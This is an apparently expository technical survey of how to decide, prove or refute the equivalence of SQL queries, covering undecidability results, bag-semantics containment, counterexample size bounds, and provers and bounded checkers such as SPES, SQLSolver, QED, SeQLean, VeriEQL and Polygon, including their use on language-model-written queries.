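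Oded Shmueli proved in 1987 that recursion makes equivalence undecidable again, even without negation. A recursive query can find every pair of airports joined by some chain of flights. If each flight carries a label, such as a letter for its airline, the query can also require the labels along the chain to form a word generated by a given context-free grammar (the kind used to describe the syntax of programming languages). Two such queries are equivalent exactly when their grammars generate the same words, which no algorithm can decide in general.

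### Containment of bags

Under set semantics, two queries are equivalent when each contains the other, and deciding equivalence is about as hard as deciding containment. Under bag semantics, there has been a simple test for the equivalence of conjunctive queries since 1993, but nobody knows whether their containment is decidable. Badia and colleagues still listed that problem as open in October 2026.

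Polynomials explain the gap. Listing tables in a query without joining them multiplies their sizes, so a query that uses table X twice and table Y once returns x²y rows if X has x rows and Y has y. `UNION ALL` adds the counts of its branches, so a union can express any polynomial whose coefficients are natural numbers. Two polynomials are equal everywhere exactly when their coefficients match, which is easy to check. Checking whether one polynomial ever exceeds another is much harder. For any polynomial p with integer coefficients, p² can be written as P − N, where P and N have no negative coefficients. The equation p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers exactly when N + 1 ≤ P for all natural-number inputs. Deciding whether such equations have solutions is Hilbert's tenth problem, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this. Bag containment is therefore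 undecidable for unions, as Yannis Ioannidis and Raghu Ramakrishnan showed in 1995.

This proof does not apply directly to a single conjunctive query, which has no `UNION ALL` to add terms. Later results come very close to proving undecidability for this case. *Bag Semantics Conjunctive Query Containment. Four Small Steps Towards Undecidability* (2024) shows that the problem becomes undecidable if a linear function is applied to the smaller query's count. Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja showed that multiplying that count by 1 + ε is enough, for any fixed rational ε > 0, on databases where two named constants differ. They could not reduce ε to 0. They also note that Chaudhuri and Vardi claimed a lower bound on the problem's difficulty in 1993 but deferred the proof to a full version of the paper that never appeared.

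Others have found decidable special cases. *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, 2026) restricts only the smaller query: wherever variables outside the output link several atoms together, each of those atoms must contain all of the variables involved. Containment then becomes a system of polynomial inequalities that an algorithm can solve, although the paper's upper bound on the worst-case running time is more than doubly exponential. Abo Khamis and Ngo show that if the larger query has no cycles, containment is equivalent to whether certain inequalities between entropies always hold, which nobody knows how to decide either. *The Complexity of Homomorphism Reconstruction Revisited* (2026) restates the general problem without queries, as deciding whether, given two structures A and B, there is a third into which A has more structure-preserving mappings than B does.

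Aref and colleagues expect that any algorithm for the general case would be completely impractical. Clustering needs only equivalence, but the open problem would matter for a score that gave partial credit when one query's rows always include another's.

### How large a counterexample has to be

A mapping proves that two queries are equivalent, but many practical checkers instead search for a database on which the queries differ. A failed search proves equivalence only if we know how large a counterexample might have to be. For queries that always finish, we can compute such a limit exactly when we can decide equivalence. If we have a limit, we can test every database up to that size, which takes finitely many cases because only the pattern of equal and unequal values matters for the queries here. Conversely, a decision procedure lets us compute the limit by checking whether a counterexample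 exists and, if one does, searching until we find the smallest. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore implies that no computable limit exists for first-order queries in general.

Since September 2026 there has been a limit for conjunctive queries that mix set and bag counting. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves that two inequivalent queries of this kind already differ on some database with at most

2^w × |Q|

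rows in total. Here |Q| is the number of atoms in the longer query, so a table that appears twice counts twice. To get w, count the different multiset variables in each atom of both queries and take the largest count. The queries must not contain comparisons such as `<`, and stored tables must not contain duplicate rows. In the customer pair, each query has one atom, and the customer number is the only multiset variable, so the limit is 2¹ × 1 = 2 rows. That is exactly what the pair needs: two vip customers called Noa.

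The proof takes two queries, Q and Q′. If they differ as set queries, they give different answers on a database with one row per atom. The remaining case is that they differ only in their counts.

1. Build a family of databases from Q. Give each of its m multiset variables its own set of new values, with sizes N₁, ..., Nₘ, and give every other variable one fixed value. For each combination of values, insert the rows that Q's atoms describe, and merge identical rows.
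2. On these databases, the number of times that Q returns its output row is a polynomial in N₁, ..., Nₘ. The same is true of Q′.
3. Q's polynomial always contains the term N₁N₂⋯Nₘ. The polynomial for Q′ contains it only if there is a multiset mapping from Q′ to Q. Because the queries are not equivalent, such a mapping is missing in at least one direction, and we can name the queries so that it is missing from Q′ to Q and Q′ has no more multiset variables than Q.
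4. The difference P of the two polynomials therefore contains N₁N₂⋯Nₘ, and no term of P has a higher degree. A polynomial like that cannot be 0 at every point where each Nⱼ is 1 or 2.
5. So the queries differ on a database in which each multiset variable takes at most two values. An atom with k multiset variables produces at most 2^k rows there, which adds up to at most 2^w × |Q|.

The paper derives step 4 from a general theorem, Noga Alon's Combinatorial Nullstellensatz, but a direct calculation also works. For m = 2, the sum P(2,2) − P(2,1) − P(1,2) + P(1,1) equals the coefficient of N₁N₂, because every other term cancels. If P were 0 at all four points, that coefficient would be 0 too. Without the special term, a similar argument would need values of Nⱼ up to m + 1 and would give a far weaker limit of |Q|(m + 1)^m rows.

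An example from the paper, retold here with flights, shows that doubling every multiset variable may be necessary. Both queries match round trips of four legs: Leg(a, b), Leg(b, c), Leg(c, d), Leg(d, a). Q counts the distinct pairs (a, b) of first and second airports, and Q′ counts the distinct pairs (a, c) of first and third airports. Each query has four atoms, and the atom Leg(a, b) in Q contains two multiset variables, so w = 2 and the limit is 2² × 4 = 16 rows.

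The construction gives a and b several values and leaves c and d with one each. Since a round trip can start at any of its airports, Q counts (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) pairs and Q′ counts 2(N₁ + N₂):

| Values of a | Values of b | Rows | Count for Q | Count for Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The queries return different results only on the last database, which has nine rows: four legs from an a to a b, two from a b to c, one from c to d, and two from d to an a.

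A database outside this family needs only three rows to tell Q and Q′ apart: a leg from airport 0 to itself, a leg from 0 to 1, and a leg from 1 to 0. Q counts three pairs, one for each leg. Q′ counts four, because the trip 1→0→1→0→1 adds the pair (1, 1), which has no direct leg. The limit of 16 rows is therefore higher than these queries need. Nobody knows whether any pair of queries needs close to 2^w rows or whether a much smaller limit would always be enough.

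### Wide tables, keys and comparisons

The exponent w can be large for tables with many columns, because without `DISTINCT` every column that a query ignores still adds a multiset variable. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* shows that merging all the ignored columns of a table into one leaves equivalence unchanged. Its example compares two ways of listing customers who bought electronics, with a join of orders, items and products. Merging reduces w from 6 to 3, which lowers the limit from 192 rows to 24.

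Keys can reduce it further, because only multiset variables in key columns then count towards the exponent. With each table's usual key, the limit for the electronics queries is 2² × 3 = 12 rows. A key can also make the two round-trip queries equivalent. If each airport has at most one departing leg, then a determines b, c and d, and both queries count the airports from which four legs lead back to the start. Foreign keys that do not form a cycle leave the exponent unchanged, but they can increase |Q| because the proof adds an atom for each row that a foreign key requires.

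The limit for tables with keys holds only if the counted key columns determine everything else that the query counts. Joins that follow foreign keys from one table to the next meet this condition. A query that counts the customers who have placed at least one order does not meet it, because the counted customer number also appears in the orders table, where it is not the key. Such queries are common in practice, but it is not known whether any computable limit exists for them.

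The limit of 2^w × |Q| still holds for comparisons with constants in several cases, including when the compared value is itself counted or returned, and when all the comparisons on a group of linked columns are strict and point the same way, such as `price < 5` in one query and `price < 3` in the other. It also holds for comparisons between two columns, such as a sale price below the list price, when keys and the output row determine both values. A two-sided range on a value that the query neither counts nor returns can fall outside all of these cases if the same column also holds a counted value.

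These results assume that another value always lies between any two values, as with fractions. They do not automatically carry over to whole numbers, where `age > 60` and `age >= 61` mean the same thing. They also do not cover sums or averages.

### Sampled programs and the worst case

An undecidability proof shows that no single algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but not how many pairs are hard or whether a language model is likely to write them. The pairs in the halting proof contain an arbitrary program P, and whether they are equivalent depends on whether P halts. Counting passengers doesn't call for a function like that. The version that loops over `details` and the one that loops over its positions can be proved equivalent by a short induction on the length of the list, since if the counts agree on the first k passengers, they agree on the first k + 1. If two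 programs differ only in their variable names, comparing their texts is enough. Fortnow notes that, despite Rice's theorem, people knew how most well-designed programs worked.

But equivalence can also be hard to decide for short, ordinary-looking code. Let f(n) try all positive whole numbers a, b and c up to n and all exponents k from 3 to n, and return `True` if it finds a^k + b^k = c^k and `False` otherwise. Let g(n) always return `False`. Both functions are a few lines long and always finish. They are equivalent because of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

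Better checkers can decide more pairs, but no checker can decide them all. How often a sampled pair remains undecided depends on the request. The passenger count is an easy case. A request for every airport that passengers can reach with any number of connections needs recursion, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of recursive programs.

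## Proving that two SQL queries always agree

A proof of equivalence has to cover databases of every size, so running the queries cannot provide one. Most automated provers instead turn each query into a formula for how many times a given row appears in its result, then try to show that the two formulas always have the same value.

### Formulas that count rows

Take a table `Passenger` with columns for name, age and flight, and write P(r) for the number of times row r occurs in it. A condition in square brackets, such as [r.age > 60], stands for 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. Researchers call a formula built from these parts a U-expression. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, give the rules for the basic operations:

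- A selection multiplies by its condition. `SELECT * FROM Passenger WHERE age > 60` becomes f(t) = P(t) × [t.age > 60], so a row keeps its count if the passenger is over 60 and gets 0 otherwise.
- A projection adds up counts. `SELECT name FROM Passenger` becomes f(t) = Σ P(r) × [t = r.name], where the sum runs over every possible row r. If two passengers are called Noa, f(Noa) is 2.
- `UNION ALL` adds the formulas of its two halves, giving f(t) + g(t).

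A join multiplies the counts of the rows it combines, and `DISTINCT` turns every count above 0 into 1. Two queries are equivalent under bag semantics exactly when their formulas are equal for every row t, whatever the tables contain. For example, this query splits the passengers by age and puts the two parts back together:

```
SELECT * FROM Passenger WHERE age > 60
UNION ALL
SELECT * FROM Passenger WHERE age <= 60
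```

Its formula is

P(t) × [t.age > 60] + P(t) × [t.age ≤ 60] = P(t) × ([t.age > 60] + [t.age ≤ 60]).

If no age is NULL, exactly one of the two brackets is 1, which leaves P(t), the formula for `SELECT * FROM Passenger`. This one-line argument holds for tables of any size.

The sums in projections are harder. They range over infinitely many possible rows r, and first-order logic, the usual language for giving problems to an SMT solver, cannot directly express such sums. The main provers differ mostly in how they handle them.

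### Cosette and UDP

*Cosette* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) combines constraint solving and theorem proving in one tool. *Verifying SQL Queries using Theories of Tables and Relations* (Mohamed, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) describes its two procedures. To prove equivalence, Cosette rewrites the formulas for both queries as sums of products and looks for a way to rename the variables in one so that it matches the other. To disprove it, Cosette searches small tables for a counterexample. Gadgil and colleagues class Cosette with the checkers whose verdicts hold only up to a size limit, but that fits only the counterexample search. Cosette takes its definition of SQL from *HoTTSQL* (2016), which allows infinite tables and infinite counts so that every sum has a value. A proof that covers infinite tables also covers the finite ones in real databases.

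The same group later developed UDP, the U-expression decision procedure. According to *Proving Cypher Query Equivalence* (2025), UDP uses a list of algebraic laws to put both formulas into a standard form, then checks whether they match apart from variable names. Wang, Pan and Cheung (2024) object in *QED* that this relies too heavily on how conditions are written. For example, UDP cannot match a + b = 0 with a = −b, although the two always agree. It also does not support NULL, so it cannot handle outer joins, which fill in NULLs where a row has no partner.

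### SPES

*A Symbolic Approach to Proving Query Equivalence Under Bag Semantics* (Zhou, Arulraj and colleagues, 2020) avoids the sums by pairing rows. Two results are the same bag if we can match their rows one to one, with identical rows in each pair. The paper's prover, SPES, first shows that both queries always return the same number of rows. It then describes one arbitrary pair of matching rows and uses an SMT solver to check whether the two can ever differ. Because that pair represents every pair, the check covers tables of any size.

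In one example, the first query adds up salaries by location for employees whose department number plus 5 equals 15. The second adds up salaries for employees in department 10, grouped by both location and department. The solver can show that both conditions select the same employees. Because all of them are in department 10, grouping by department as well doesn't split any location, so both queries return one row per location with the same totals.

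This works only when the queries have a similar structure. Mohamed and colleagues note that SPES cannot handle two queries with different numbers of joins, and Wang and colleagues note that its rules for keys cover joins of a table to itself but not joins between two different tables. These gaps do little harm when SPES is used as intended, to find repeated work in cloud databases, because a missed equivalence only means that the database does some work twice. SPES found overlapping computation in 27% of 9,486 queries from Ant Financial.

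### SQLSolver

*Proving Query Equivalence Using Linear Integer Arithmetic* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deals with the sums directly. Linear integer arithmetic allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. The paper's prover, SQLSolver, extends it to include sums of any length.

Suppose one query lists the names of passengers with `age > 60` and another lists those with `age >= 61`, where ages are whole numbers. For a given name, each possible row r adds an amount a to the count in the first query and b to the count in the second. Both amounts are P(r) if the row has that name and an age of at least 61, and 0 otherwise. Since a = b for every row, the two totals are always equal. If ages could be fractions, a passenger aged 60.5 would contribute the pair (a, b) = (1, 0), and the totals could differ. SQLSolver uses an ordinary arithmetic formula to describe the totals that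 such pairs can add up to, then uses an SMT solver to check whether the two totals can differ.

SQLSolver replaces a product of two unknowns, which is not linear, with a new variable that can take values the product could not. If the totals cannot differ even then, the queries are equivalent. If the solver finds a difference, Ding and colleagues explain, the queries may still be equivalent, so SQLSolver has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

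SQLSolver also requires the `ORDER BY` clauses of the two queries to match one for one, with the same columns and directions, so it can't decide whether queries that reach the same order in different ways are equivalent. *Logos* (2026) addresses order-sensitive rewrites with a machine-checked definition of SQL and guidance from a language model. In 2024, Mohamed and colleagues still rated SQLSolver ahead of the other tools in speed and the range of SQL it supports. They placed their own solver, which did not yet support aggregation, between SPES and SQLSolver.

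### QED

Wang and colleagues use an SMT solver both when simplifying the formulas and when comparing them. This helps with query pairs like the following, adapted from their main example. The `Member` table lists the passengers in a loyalty scheme, and its key ensures that each passenger appears only once.

```
A: SELECT b.passenger, SUM(b.price)
   FROM Booking b JOIN Member m ON b.passenger = m.passenger
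   GROUP BY b.passenger

B: SELECT s.passenger, s.total
   FROM (SELECT passenger, SUM(price) AS total
         FROM Booking GROUP BY passenger) s
   JOIN Member m ON s.passenger = m.passenger
```

Both queries return the total that each member has spent. Earlier provers treat `SUM` as an unknown function and try to show that it receives the same rows in A and B. This fails because A adds up only members' bookings, while the inner part of B adds up everyone's. When QED compares the sums, it also uses the surrounding query, which shows that only members can appear in either result. For any member, both sums cover the same bookings, so the totals are equal. Without the key, a member listed twice would have a doubled total in A and two rows in B.

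QED's method is complete for queries built from selection, projection, joins and `UNION ALL`, with or without primary keys. This means it proves every true equivalence, as long as the solver can decide every question about the queries' conditions. These conditions can include arithmetic, while the older theory covered only equalities and inequalities. In practice, solvers sometimes fail to reach an answer, and the guarantee does not extend to `DISTINCT`, `GROUP BY` or `EXISTS`.

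QED can handle some queries with aggregates, as the example shows, but its formulas encode only that an aggregate gives equal outputs for equal inputs. They don't define an average, so QED cannot prove that `AVG(x)` equals `SUM(x)/COUNT(x)`. According to Gadgil and colleagues, aggregates are the largest category among the failures that QED's developers report.

### How many pairs the provers settle

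The usual test uses query pairs from Apache Calcite, an open-source toolkit for building query optimisers, which look for fast ways to run database queries. Each pair contains a query before and after a rewrite.

| Prover | Results published | Source of pairs | Proved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDP | 2020 | Calcite | 30 of 232 | 13% |
| EQUITAS (set semantics) | 2020 | Calcite | 67 of 232 | 29% |
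| SPES | 2020 | Calcite | 95 of 232 | 41% |
| QED | 2024 | Calcite | 299 of 444 | 67% |
| QED | 2024 | CockroachDB | 979 of 1,287 | 76% |

EQUITAS is the predecessor of SPES. The first three figures come from the abstract of Zhou and colleagues' paper, whose introduction gives 34 for UDP instead of 30. The set of Calcite pairs nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024, so the shares for SPES and QED are not directly comparable. However, Wang and colleagues report that QED proves more than twice as many pairs as the best earlier prover.

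These pairs are also probably easier to check than sampled queries. An optimiser rule usually makes one kind of change, whereas two queries that a model writes independently can differ in many ways at once. *ReSequel* (2026) reports that SQLSolver and similar checkers did not support most of the model-generated queries in its tests, often because they did not recognise the syntax.

Low coverage is acceptable in some uses. In *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs*, Mang, He and colleagues (2025) look for database bugs by running pairs of equivalent queries and checking whether the results match. A language model proposes the pairs, and the system discards any that SQLSolver cannot prove equivalent. For one query with an outer join, the model proposed a correct replacement and another that handled NULLs incorrectly. Discarding an equivalent pair only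 loses a possible test, and the remaining pairs still exposed 41 previously unknown bugs. Low coverage is a bigger problem for clustering, which needs a decision on every pair.

### SeQLean

Gadgil and colleagues built SeQLean to check model-written queries against each other. A language model translates the same question into SQL twice, once aiming for speed and once for readability, so the two queries are likely to have different structures. SeQLean then tries to prove in Lean that they are equivalent. The argument is that two translations are unlikely to be wrong in exactly the same way, though a misleading question could still cause the same error in both.

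Under SeQLean's set semantics, the two queries for vip customers are equivalent, even though one of them creates duplicates. Gadgil and colleagues defend set semantics by pointing out that real tables usually have a primary key and therefore no duplicates, but a query can create duplicates from such a table, as this one did.

The search for a proof starts with a Lean tactic, a program that tries to build a proof automatically. It tries quick simplifications first, then slower methods. The most general method replaces the claim that two results are equal with the claim that any row is in one exactly when it is in the other. A selection then becomes an "and", a union becomes an "or", and a projection becomes "there is a row such that". Lean's general-purpose automation then tries to prove the resulting logical statement about the stored tables. Whichever method succeeds, Lean checks the finished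 proof.

If the tactic fails, a language model tries to prove or refute the statement. Its prompt contains the statement, the table definitions and up to 200 relevant theorems and definitions. Lean checks each proof or counterexample the model produces, so a wrong suggestion can't count as a proof. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, for at most five rounds.

SeQLean's tests used 397 query pairs from Calcite, 393 of them equivalent, and 64 from research papers, 35 of them equivalent. The tactic proved 110 of the equivalent Calcite pairs (28%) and 26 of the equivalent pairs from papers (74%). The language model added only two proofs in the first set and one in the second. It added more counterexamples than proofs, disproving seven pairs from the papers in addition to the eight that a random search had disproved. Most of the failures on Calcite occurred because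 SeQLean could not read the SQL (136 pairs) or ran out of time (128 pairs). It exhausted its methods on only 21 pairs.

Neither set contains pairs of translations of the same question. Gadgil and colleagues tested a handful of such pairs from Spider2, a benchmark of large business databases. One of the queries reads thirty tables, and Lean checked the proof for its pair in about ninety seconds on a laptop. The three pairs printed in the paper differ only slightly, for example in the names of intermediate tables or an explicit type conversion. These results suggest that long queries are manageable, but the paper doesn't report how often SeQLean can prove two independent translations equivalent.

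### The variance example

SeQLean does better than the other provers when equivalence depends on a mathematical fact. In this pair, `obs` is a table of measurements x in groups g:

```
SELECT g FROM obs GROUP BY g
HAVING AVG(x*x) >= AVG(x)*AVG(x)

SELECT g FROM obs GROUP BY g
```

The queries are equivalent if the `HAVING` condition never removes a group. For n measurements with mean μ,

AVG(x²) − μ² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)².

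The right-hand side is the variance, an average of squares, so it cannot be negative and the condition always holds. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains the facts about sums that this argument needs, and SeQLean's tactic finds the proof without help. VeriEQL, a checker that covers tables up to a chosen size, confirmed that the two queries agree on tables of up to three rows but timed out on larger ones. QED could not prove them equivalent. SeQLean's tactic could not prove a similar pair that depends on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality until someone added the inequality as a lemma.

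The proof assumes exact numbers and no missing measurements, and the queries can disagree if either assumption fails. If every x in a group is NULL, the condition is "unknown" and the first query drops the group. Rounding can have the same effect. For example, if a group has three measurements of 0.1 and the database adds them one at a time in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, `AVG(x*x)` is 0.010000000000000002 and `AVG(x)*AVG(x)` is 0.010000000000000004. The first query then drops the group and the second keeps it.

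### Fifteen false counterexamples

SeQLean's random search also produced counterexamples for 15 Calcite pairs. Lean verified all of the counterexamples, but none of the 15 pairs was among the four known to be inequivalent. Gadgil and colleagues discarded all of these counterexamples as artefacts of their model of SQL.

Lean correctly determined that the two expressions SeQLean had written in Lean gave different results on each of the 15 databases, but the comparison did not correspond to the original problem. One likely reason is that the search ignored the keys and foreign keys that came with the pairs, so it could choose databases that these rules forbid. Ignoring the rules can matter a lot. On the same pairs, VeriEQL returned 23 counterexamples with the rules switched off, of which one was genuine, and four with them on, all genuine.

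A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement describes what a real database does. Gadgil and colleagues noticed the problem because the right answers for the Calcite pairs were already known. Nobody has those answers for queries sampled in response to a new request.

They argue that their proofs of equivalence are unaffected, because an error of this kind would make a true equivalence unprovable and not make a false one provable. That does not hold for every modelling error. One of the equivalences they prove says that a least-squares line passes through the average point of its data:

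`REGR_INTERCEPT(y, x) + REGR_SLOPE(y, x) * AVG(x)` = `AVG(y)`

If all the x values in a group are the same, calculating the slope means dividing by zero. Lean defines the result as 0, so the equation holds and the proof covers this case too, which the paper presents as a convenience. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, returns NULL for the slope instead. For a group with the two points (1, 2) and (1, 4), the left side is therefore NULL and the right side is 3, so SeQLean has proved two queries equivalent that give different results in practice.

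### Rewrites of real queries

In the largest test on model-written SQL, Narasayya and Chaudhuri of Microsoft asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 for faster versions of queries from four customers' databases and three public benchmarks (*Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, 2026). About 32% of the rewrites returned different results from the original query on the existing data. The researchers discarded these and kept the more than 3,100 that matched.

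Newer models can do much better. On the 180 queries of *SQL-RewriteBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 produced only nine rewrites that failed or were unsafe, although 121 of its rewrites ran slower than the original. DeepSeek-V4 produced 44 unsafe rewrites, and 72 of Kimi-K2.5's rewrites did not run.

Matching results on one database do not prove that two queries are equivalent, so Narasayya and Chaudhuri's method, QO-Verify, uses the optimiser in Microsoft SQL Server. The optimiser rewrites a query using rules that preserve its result, such as swapping the two tables in an inner join, and keeps a compact record of every version it reaches. QO-Verify runs the optimiser on both queries and looks for a version that appears in both records. If it finds one, the queries are equivalent. Otherwise it returns "unknown", because the optimiser may lack the right rule.

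QO-Verify proved more than 1,150 of the 3,100 rewrites equivalent, or about 37%, and typically took just over a second. QED could not prove any of the rewrites of customers' queries. If the 32% of rewrites that were wrong is a share of all those that ran, about 4,600 ran in total. Of these, about a quarter were proved equivalent, and over 40% matched on the existing data but remained unproved.

The 37% is probably too high for sampled queries, because the rate depends heavily on what the models were asked to do. QO-Verify proved 95% of the rewrites equivalent to the originals when the prompt asked only for hints on how to run the query, which often leave its logic unchanged, but only 8% when the model could rewrite the query freely. The proved rewrites also tended to be less useful. The best rewrite with matching results cut the running time of the median query by 38%, while the best proved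 one cut it by 6% or less.

"Unknown" can also be the right answer for a pair that looks equivalent. One query in the paper, adapted from a benchmark, returns a shop's total sales and its sales under a promotion. The model's rewrite calculates both in one pass, adding 0 to the promotion total for each sale without a promotion. QO-Verify returned "unknown" for this pair. The rewrite as printed is not equivalent, because if the shop made sales but none under a promotion, the original returns NULL for the promotion total and the rewrite returns 0. Narasayya and Chaudhuri used the pair to derive a new rule for the optimiser, which is correct because it uses NULL in place of the 0.

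## Searching for a database on which two SQL queries differ

When a prover cannot show that two queries are equivalent, a bounded check can look for a database on which their results differ. It limits the number of rows in each table and uses an SMT solver to search within that limit. The solver's formula leaves the row values unknown, so it covers every database within the limit, whereas running both queries on one database tests only that case.

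### The hotel example

Ding and colleagues illustrate the method with a table of hotels, each with an id, a star rating and a price:

```
A: SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE star < 4
   UNION ALL
   SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE price < 500

B: SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE star < 4
```

With a limit of one row, the check has four steps:

1. Describe the table by four unknowns: the hotel's id, stars and price, and a true-or-false flag for whether the row exists at all. The flag lets the same formula cover the empty table.
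2. Describe the results. A has room for two rows, one from each half of the union. The first exists exactly when the hotel exists and has fewer than four stars, and the second exactly when the hotel exists and costs less than 500. B has room for one row, with the same condition as A's first.
3. State that the results differ. Under bag semantics, this means that some row occurs more often in one result than in the other.
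4. Ask the solver for values that satisfy all of these statements at once.

There are four kinds of hotel to consider:

| Stars | Price | Copies in A | Copies in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 600 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

The solver might return the table with the single row (id 1, 3 stars, price 400), which A lists twice and B lists once. It could also return a table with a single five-star hotel priced at 400. Under set semantics, only the five-star hotel would distinguish the queries, because A's two copies of the three-star hotel would count as one.

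### VeriEQL

Much of the later work builds on the checker from *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). *VeriEQL* gives each value a second flag for NULL and adds the database's rules to the formula as conditions, so the solver can return only databases that obey them. For example, a primary key becomes the condition that no two rows have the same values in the key columns.

The main test of VeriEQL used 23,994 queries that people had submitted to LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. All of them had passed the site's tests. VeriEQL compared each one with a correct query for the same exercise and found a counterexample for 3,586 of them, or 15%. Many of the site's tests had left out NULL. In MySQL, a widely used database system, the two queries gave different results on 3,584 of the counterexamples. They should have differed on the other two as well, but a previously unknown bug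 in MySQL made the results match.

Without the rules, VeriEQL returned 11,390 counterexamples on the same queries, but only 2,754 of them were genuine.

The formulas grow quickly with the row limit. VeriEQL creates a list of unknown rows for every intermediate result, and each list has to be long enough for the worst case. A join of two tables with n rows each needs n² rows and a join of three needs n³, so with a limit of five rows the three-way join needs 125. Comparing the final results makes the formulas larger still, because bags have no order. Any row of one result might match any row of the other, so the formula has to count the matches for each row.

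Ding and colleagues measure the size of a formula in nodes, counting each variable or operator as one node. The formula for the hotel pair has 179 nodes, even with one row and no joins. A pair of queries from Spider, a benchmark of questions with reference queries, has 29 nodes in total, but its formula has 2,916 nodes with a limit of one row and 18,001 with a limit of three.

### What an empty search proves

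If the solver proves that no suitable values exist, and the formula describes the real database system correctly, then the two queries return the same result on every database that obeys the stated rules and has at most N rows in each table. The queries could still return different results on a database with more than N rows in some table.

VeriEQL starts with a limit of one row and raises it until it finds a counterexample or ten minutes have passed. If it finds no counterexample but finishes at least the one-row search, it labels the pair "checked". The strength of this guarantee varies widely. Among the checked LeetCode pairs, VeriEQL reached five rows on 71%, ten rows on 28% and a hundred rows on 3%.

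He and colleagues went through all 34 checked pairs in a smaller suite, which they had collected from earlier research, and found that seven of them, a fifth, were not equivalent. Two of the seven needed a database with over a thousand rows. One of those two pairs looks for airlines with many flights. Both queries join airlines to flights and return the airline's name, but they group the flights differently:

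```
A: GROUP BY name, year, month, day  HAVING COUNT(fid) > 1000
B: GROUP BY name, day               HAVING COUNT(fid) > 1000
```

As long as each flight belongs to one airline, both queries return nothing on a table with 1,000 flights or fewer. If an airline has 501 flights on 1 January and 500 on 1 February, B adds the two counts because both dates are the first of a month, so it returns the airline. A counts each date separately and returns nothing. Cosette, the older tool from the last section, did find a database on which the queries differ for each of the two pairs, because it tries some larger databases before it has finished with the small ones.

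A fifth is probably too high for everyday queries. When He and colleagues inspected 50 of the checked LeetCode pairs, all were equivalent, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%. They think their results support the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that a few rows can expose most mistakes in queries. The main exceptions they name are queries with a large constant in a `COUNT` condition and those with `LIMIT`.

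*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* makes the stronger claim that a search that ends without finding a difference "proves nothing". That is too strong, since an exhaustive search does show that the queries agree on every database up to the size searched. It proves them equivalent only if that size is large enough that any difference would have appeared, as with the limit given earlier for conjunctive queries.

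Ding and colleagues call a checker "sound" if its proofs of equivalence can be trusted and "complete" if its counterexamples can be trusted. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* instead uses "complete" for a procedure that decides equivalence for every pair of queries in a class. Naming the outcome as a proof of equivalence, a counterexample or no verdict is clearer than using these terms.

A search that finds no differing database gives no verdict if it stops below the limit needed to prove equivalence, but tools often label the queries equivalent. The algorithm in Ding and colleagues' checker returns "EQ" after an empty search, and they note that checkers of this kind output "equivalent" by default when they run out of time. Clustering queries by these labels will merge pairs for which the tool merely found no difference.

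### Polygon

VeriEQL's formula has to describe every way rows can pass through a query. *Polygon* (Zhao, Wang and Wang, 2025) searches these possibilities in smaller portions. In its example, taken from LeetCode, a query must return the customer's name and number of contacts for each invoice. An incorrect query matches contacts to customers by email address. If Alice and Bob share an address, and Bob has one contact and one invoice, the incorrect query counts Bob's contact more than once.

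VeriEQL took 132 seconds to find a difference between the original queries, and the solver spent 121 of them on the formula for two rows per table. Polygon instead picks a pattern for each operation in the query. For a join of two customers with two contacts, one pattern is that the first customer matches the second contact and no other pair matches. Each of the four pairs either matches or doesn't, so this join has 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Once Polygon has fixed the patterns, the formula is short, and the solver took 0.02 seconds on the formula that led to a counterexample.

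If no database fits the chosen patterns and makes the queries return different results, Polygon finds which choices conflict and changes them. It can also rule out many patterns at once by leaving some choices open. The patterns together cover every database within the limit, so splitting up the search does not cause Polygon to miss any.

On VeriEQL's full collection of 24,455 query pairs, with a one-minute limit per pair, Polygon found counterexamples for 5,497 and VeriEQL for 3,177. Polygon's median time on the pairs for which it found a counterexample was 0.1 seconds.

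Polygon can also look for one database that divides many queries into groups, which is close to what clustering requires. Zhao and colleagues built tests of 50 queries, with 25 from each of two groups that a bounded checker had distinguished. Polygon found a database that separated the groups in 94% of 4,245 such tests, in a median of 3.7 seconds. Comparing 50 queries pair by pair would take up to 1,225 checks. But queries that return the same result on the database Polygon finds may still differ on another.

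### SQLution

Ding and colleagues' checker, SQLution, was new in November 2026. It avoids the lists by using U-expressions, the formulas from the last section that count how often a row occurs in a result. Write h for the number of times a hotel occurs in the table. SQLution then asks the solver for a hotel with

h × [star < 4] + h × [price < 500] ≠ h × [star < 4].

This formula has 26 nodes instead of 179. The terms with `star` cancel, so the two queries differ exactly when the table contains a hotel that costs less than 500, which agrees with the four cases above. Because the formula describes a single arbitrary row, SQLution does not need to build lists for intermediate results or match every row of one result with every row of the other.

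Projections and aggregates still produce sums over infinitely many possible rows. SQLution makes these sums finite by limiting how many different rows a table may contain. If a table contains only copies of x₁ and x₂, a sum over all possible rows reduces to the terms for x₁ and x₂. SQLution uses a set of rules to determine which rows can contribute to each sum, including nested sums.

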